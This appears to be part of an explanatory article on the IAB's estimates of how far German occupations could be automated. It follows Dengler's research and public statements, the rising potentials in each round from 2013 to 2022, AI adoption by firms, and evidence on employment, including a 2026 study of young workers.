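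The 2016 figures also varied a lot by region. Kropp and Dengler found that the share of employees in high-potential occupations ranged from 14.3 per cent in Vorpommern-Rügen, on the Baltic coast, to 51 per cent in Dingolfing-Landau, a manufacturing district in Bavaria. The range was narrower, from 15 to 38 per cent, across regional labour markets, which combine districts that people commute between.

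For 2019, the coders considered automated data analysis and software that simulates designs, production or financing. In *Folgen des technologischen Wandels für den Arbeitsmarkt* ("Consequences of technological change for the labour market"), Dengler and Matthes (2021) found the largest increases in skilled and specialist occupations. Security occupations are at the top of IAB's chart of the changes by segment, *Substituierbarkeitspotenziale nach Berufssegmenten* (2021). BERUFENET had also gained more than 200 tasks that machines could not do and about 30 new occupations, but these additions did not stop the rise.

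| Average substitution potential (%) | 2013 | 2019 | Change 2016–2019 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers | 46.0 | 58.9 | +0.7 |
| Skilled workers | 45.4 | 58.1 | +4.6 |
| Specialists | 33.4 | 44.6 | +4.3 |
| Experts | 18.8 | 26.1 | +1.8 |

The 2019 figures come from IAB's *Substituierbarkeitspotenziale nach Anforderungsniveau* (2021). No skill level's average potential rose by as much as 5 percentage points after 2016, but the share of employees in high-potential occupations rose by 9 points. An occupation that moves from 69 to 71 per cent has hardly changed, but all its employees are now counted in that share. The averages are therefore a better guide to the pace of change.

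Up to 2019, experts were still the least affected group, and their automation potential had risen the least since 2013. But in the next update, *Folgen des technologischen Wandels für den Arbeitsmarkt* (2024), the first under Dengler's new name, Grienberger, Matthes and Paulus found that the potential had risen most in IT and science occupations, which had previously been hard to automate. They state in the subtitle that highly skilled workers in particular are feeling the effects of digitalisation. Kropp and colleagues report that the potential of these occupations rose by about 20 points in Thuringia. They attribute the shift towards specialists and experts to artificial intelligence that is now good enough for productive use, including generative systems that write text and program code.

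The old categories no longer fit well, because in 2014 a task counted as routine if a computer could replace it, whereas Kropp and colleagues write about non-routine tasks that computers can replace. They also separate three possible causes of the rise since 2013: new judgements about what machines can do, changes in the core tasks of occupations, and movement of employees between occupations, which had very little influence in Thuringia.

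The four rounds make Frey and Osborne's forecast look less extreme than it did in 2015. After nine years, the share of employees in high-potential occupations was closer to Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent than to Dengler and Matthes's original 15 per cent, even though Dengler and Matthes count tasks. Their 15 per cent was a fair estimate for 2013. It did not predict the following decade well, but they had not presented it as a forecast.

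Other researchers' measures give some support to the IAB's coding. In 2023, Heß, Janssen and Leber compared the potentials with scores by the economist Michael Webb, who matched the wording of patents with job descriptions. Kropp and colleagues cite this as a sign of broad agreement between the methods. They also found that the latest changes in the potentials fit well with an index by Paweł Gmyrek and colleagues (2025) of how strongly AI affects different occupations. These comparisons support the ranking of occupations more than the percentages, since the measures use different scales.

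## Does technical potential mean job loss? Public views and present role

By the 2022 round of estimates, 38 per cent of German employees worked in occupations with a high substitution potential. Dengler has argued since the first estimates that such a figure doesn't show how many jobs will be lost. Her argument has changed little in ten years, despite large changes in the technology.

### Ten years of public statements

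In 2016 Dengler presented the first estimates in a four-page paper for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which is close to Germany's Social Democrats. Dengler called fears of massive job losses "unfounded" in the English version, but "at present unfounded" in the abstract of the German version. The words "at present" matter because the estimates covered only the technology of 2013.

In 2017 Dengler contributed to a debate in the journal *ifo Schnelldienst* about whether digitalisation would bring prosperity or inequality and job losses. She framed her article as an open question about whether to expect fewer jobs or more. The other contributors included Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, whose survey-based estimates were, like hers, far below Frey and Osborne's.

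Dengler gave a much fuller account in March 2019 to a study commission of the Bundestag, the German parliament, on vocational training in the digital world of work. In the written version, *Substituierbarkeitspotenziale von Berufen und Veränderbarkeit von Berufsbildern* ("Substitution potentials of occupations and the changeability of occupational profiles"; Dengler, 2019), she explained why firms may leave a task to people even when a machine could do it. The machine may cost more than the worker or do the job less well. Some customers will pay extra for bread rolls from a craft bakery. The law may forbid a machine to do the task, or ethical problems may remain unresolved.

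She also told the commission that automation creates work, because someone has to build and service the robots and lower prices can raise demand. She cited an IAB projection that digitalisation would eliminate 1.5 million jobs by 2035 and create about as many. For comparison, 7.9 million people worked in high-potential occupations in 2016, about five times the projected losses.

Dengler expected occupations to change rather than disappear. Between 2013 and 2016, tasks such as calculating and making models had become rarer in BERUFENET, while new ones, such as using simulation software, had appeared. Entirely new occupations, such as data scientist, were uncommon. She warned the commission not to read the potentials as a forecast of job losses for a region or an industry. She thought they showed where people needed to adapt and where productivity could rise, and that society had to decide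 how to use them.

Dengler mainly recommended further training, and not only for people with few qualifications. Firms had so far relied mostly on young recruits to bring in new technical knowledge. She argued that this would no longer be enough, because knowledge now goes out of date within a working life. Workers would also need social skills, such as communication and self-management. They should also learn several ways of getting a result, so that knowledge of older production methods survives.

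This was one of several times Dengler advised policymakers. She helped write two longer IAB submissions to the same commission, and in 2024 she and 17 others wrote an IAB statement on structural change for the German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the federal government. The public can look up the estimates in the Job-Futuromat, a website run by the IAB and the Federal Employment Agency. According to Kropp and colleagues, users can change the list of tasks to fit their own job and see how the potential changes. This partly makes up for BERUFENET's use of the same description for everyone in an occupation, though the national estimates still use the standard lists.

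Dengler's emphasis has moved from calming fears to preparing for change. In 2016 her main message was that mass job losses were not coming. In 2018 she and Matthes gave an interview about combining practical experience with new digital skills, and in 2019 she focused on training. A joint interview in May 2026 was headlined "Es geht nicht darum, was KI uns wegnehmen könnte, sondern welche Chancen entstehen" ("It's not about what AI could take away from us, but what opportunities arise"). The tone has become more optimistic even though the share of employees in high-potential occupations has more than doubled since the first estimates. The two are consistent if high potential mainly means higher productivity, but the optimism depends more on that assumption now than it did in 2016.

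### Why a high potential could still cost jobs

Dengler herself provided one of the best arguments for being more worried when she told the commission in 2019 that only a few occupations had changed as fast as the technology. Dental technicians are an extreme example from later rounds. BERUFENET listed the same seven core tasks for them in 2013 and 2022. The coders judged that machines could do one of these tasks in 2013, making wax models, and six in 2022, all except implant work.

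Workers can lose their jobs even if their occupation survives. Suppose 100,000 people work in an occupation and machines take over tasks that fill half their time. Then 50,000 people can produce the same output. Employment will stay near 100,000 only if customers want about twice as much of the product or workers take on new tasks. Dengler mentions both possibilities, but the substitution potential measures neither.

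Generative AI also weakens the older advice to move up to more skilled work, because further training is less of a safeguard if the new job is as exposed as the old one. The technical potential for automating translators' work rose by 83 percentage points between 2013 and 2022. Hall and Santiago-Vela (2025), in *Kompetenzanforderungen an Erwerbstätige in der digitalen Arbeitswelt* ("Skill requirements for workers in the digital world of work"), note that graduates are now the most exposed to AI.

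Hall and Santiago-Vela also warn against an "exposure fallacy", the assumption that people whose work AI can affect will necessarily lose their jobs. AI can replace some experts and make others more productive. BIBB, the federal vocational training institute where they presented this work, similarly says that studies so far have found changes in tasks rather than large-scale replacement of human work by machines. But it adds that generative AI could be more disruptive than earlier technologies, and that data on individual employees are still limited.

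### How much of the potential firms use

Dengler and people who are more worried about AI can agree on what machines are able to do but disagree about how much of this firms will use, and how fast. Speed matters because if firms take twenty years, many of the affected workers will have retired and others will have had time to retrain, but retirement and retraining won't help much if firms take only three.

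Two thirds of German establishments used no AI in the second half of 2025, according to IAB's *Fast 90 Prozent der Betriebe ohne KI-Nutzung sehen keine Anwendungsmöglichkeiten* ("Almost 90 per cent of establishments without AI see no uses for it"). Of these, 88 per cent saw no suitable use, or nearly 60 per cent of all establishments. This supports Dengler's view that technical feasibility is only a first condition. But each establishment counts equally, whatever its size, so the share of employees whose employer uses AI could be much higher than one third.

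Mauer (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz am Arbeitsplatz* ("Artificial intelligence at the workplace"), reports that a large part of employees' AI use is informal and not built into company processes. Employers may therefore not know how much AI their staff use. AI gets better ratings for productivity where firms have integrated it, according to IAB's *Künstliche Intelligenz wird produktiver eingeschätzt, wenn sie in Betriebsabläufe integriert ist* (2026) ("Artificial intelligence gets higher productivity ratings when it is integrated into operations"). The effects on employment so far may be small partly because firms have barely begun to reorganise work around AI. If so, they are a poor guide to the effects over the next few years.

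In a survey that Kropp and colleagues cite, almost two thirds of firms regarded the extensive training AI requires as an obstacle to introducing it. The training Dengler recommends would therefore help firms use more of the technical potential, as well as helping workers keep up.

Projections of the total number of jobs depend heavily on the same unknowns. Zika, Hassemer and colleagues (2025) modelled a 15-year scenario in which AI raises annual economic growth by 0.8 percentage points on average. According to Kropp and colleagues' summary, AI eliminates almost as many jobs as it creates in this scenario, but industries and skill requirements change a lot. A paper from the Austrian parliament on AI and the loss of skills notes that such models need assumptions about investment, the speed of adoption and growth. The paper also criticises studies of technical potential for underestimating how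 hard new technology is to introduce, and for relying on standardised job descriptions that miss informal work and experience. Both criticisms apply to the IAB's work, though the first supports Dengler's warning against reading the potentials as a forecast.

### What has happened to employment so far

One simple test is whether occupations that machines could largely do in 2013 have since lost jobs. Dengler and Matthes included some first evidence on automation risk and employment growth in their 2018 article. In December 2020, Dengler, Bernd Fitzenberger, Christian Kagerl and Matthes returned to the question using the Job-Futuromat. They reported that both employment growth and shortages of skilled workers vary with an occupation's substitution potential. The shortages matter because a firm that automates when it can't find staff doesn't have to dismiss anyone.

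Later figures show only a weak link between technical potential and employment change. Kropp and colleagues compared the 2013 potentials with the change in employment up to 2024, for occupations with more than 100 employees in Thuringia. Occupations with a higher potential gained slightly more jobs, but the effect, though statistically significant, was negligible in size. For Germany as a whole, they cite a link in the 2024 update that was negative but also not strong.

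Warehouse work explains much of Thuringia's result. Warehouse helpers had a potential of 66 per cent in 2013, yet their number grew by 5,700, more than in any other occupation in the state. Online retail probably created more warehouse work than machines took over. Because the comparison uses absolute numbers of jobs, one large occupation can skew the overall result. Another calculation by Kropp and colleagues, however, indicates that employment shifted a little towards work that is harder to automate. If every occupation had kept its 2013 share of employment, Thuringia's average potential in 2022 would have been 57.3 per cent instead of 55.8 per cent.

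Neither result separates the effect of automation from other changes in these occupations. A factory closure or a boom in deliveries can hide the effect of a machine. Firms may also have automated some of the tasks well before 2013, in which case those jobs were lost before the comparison began. The results are evidence against a simple rule that high technical potential leads to large job losses within a decade. They provide much less evidence about smaller effects, or about AI that arrived near the end of the period.

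In 2021, Dengler and the IAB researcher Stefanie Gundert published a study in the *European Sociological Review* on the relationship between digital transformation and how insecure employees feel in their jobs. Dengler later worked on a comparison between countries. Fear of losing a job is not evidence that the job will disappear, because employees may not know what their employer plans. But the fear can be a burden even if the job survives, so employment figures alone would miss part of the effect on workers.

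Dengler has also studied whether automation affects women and men differently, including in a 63-page report with Matthes for the federal government's Third Gender Equality Report. In Thuringia, women work in more replaceable occupations than men within most occupational segments, but their overall average is lower because more of them work in segments with low automation potential. AI could change this because it can now process documents and answer enquiries, and women hold three quarters of the jobs in the segment where much of this work is done. Kropp and colleagues also warn that women may benefit less from AI because they more often do work that requires few IT skills.

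### Young workers and the October 2026 study

The most recent evidence comes from Dengler's IAB colleagues. In *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger* ("AI as a job killer for people starting their careers?"), Arntz, Dinelli and Schlenker (2026) compared full-time employment since 2022 in occupations that AI affects strongly and in those it affects less, and found no general fall in employment due to AI. IAB's press release, *KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen* (2026) ("AI not a job killer so far, but new entrants increasingly affected"), gives the figures by age.

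| Age | Change in full-time employment in strongly affected occupations, relative to less affected ones |
|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.2 percentage points lower |
| 30–39 | Almost 6 points higher |
| 40–64 | About 5 points higher |

The negative link for people in their twenties is small and not statistically significant, but it has grown over time. The weak economy mattered more. In occupations in struggling sectors, employment of this age group fell by 4.2 per cent between 2022 and 2025. Oliver Schlenker, one of the three researchers, concluded that AI had probably played a fairly minor role overall.

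The researchers found a possible warning sign for young people in manufacturing and in occupations that do not usually require a degree, even though AI affects these occupations less on average than graduate ones. Schlenker discussed why generative AI can compete with young workers in particular, and how older workers can benefit, in an interview with Lohner (2026) in *Wie stark KI Berufseinsteiger unter Druck setzt* ("How much pressure AI puts on people starting their careers").

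The study compares occupations, so it would miss any effect AI had on all of them equally. The better growth for older workers does not prove that AI helped them, because demand for the same occupations may have been rising anyway. Still, the pattern by age adds to Dengler's 2019 case for further training. If firms hire fewer young recruits, experienced staff will need even more training, and young people will have fewer chances to gain experience.

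### Old estimates and present projects

The latest potentials are based on the technology of 2022, which predates today's AI agents. Expert-level software developers had a potential of only 37 per cent, which is hard to defend now that agents can write and test whole programs with little help. Kropp and colleagues still used the 2022 potentials in 2026, although they combined them with employment figures from 2024.

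IAB's list *All publications on the topic "Arbeitsmarkt und künstliche Intelligenz"* ("Labour market and artificial intelligence"), which runs to October 2026, includes no newer national round of estimates. This delay is normal, because the IAB published each of the four earlier rounds two years after the technology it described. Estimates for 2025 would therefore be due in 2027, though a two-year delay matters more when the technology changes this quickly.

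Dengler is now a researcher in the IAB unit "Occupations in the Transformation". One of the two projects that the IAB lists as ongoing examines how far the substitution potentials have been realised over the past ten years. This bears directly on the disagreement about how much of this potential firms use. If the researchers can establish which tasks judged replaceable in 2013 are now done by machines, they can estimate how long firms take to adopt a technology that already works. They could also find out whether people in the affected occupations took on other tasks or whether their number fell.

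BERUFENET alone would not be enough for this. A task may stay on an occupation's list because it is still essential, even if software now does most of it. It may also disappear for reasons unrelated to automation, such as a new training regulation. Surveys of firms or employees could help distinguish these cases.

The other project is the Occupational Panel for 2012 to 2022, an earlier version of which Dengler, Markus Janser and Florian Lehmer described in a 2023 article. A panel follows the same occupations from year to year, so researchers can study whether employment in an occupation changed after its potential rose, rather than only compare different occupations, such as warehouse workers and nurses. This removes the effect of lasting differences between occupations, but not of events that hit one occupation, such as the growth of online retail. With suitable wage data, researchers could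 ask the same question about pay, which Dengler has also studied in a completed project on the potentials, employment and wages. The panel ends in 2022, so researchers can use it to study how occupations responded to earlier digital technology but not to the generative AI behind the current debate, which was only then coming into wide use.
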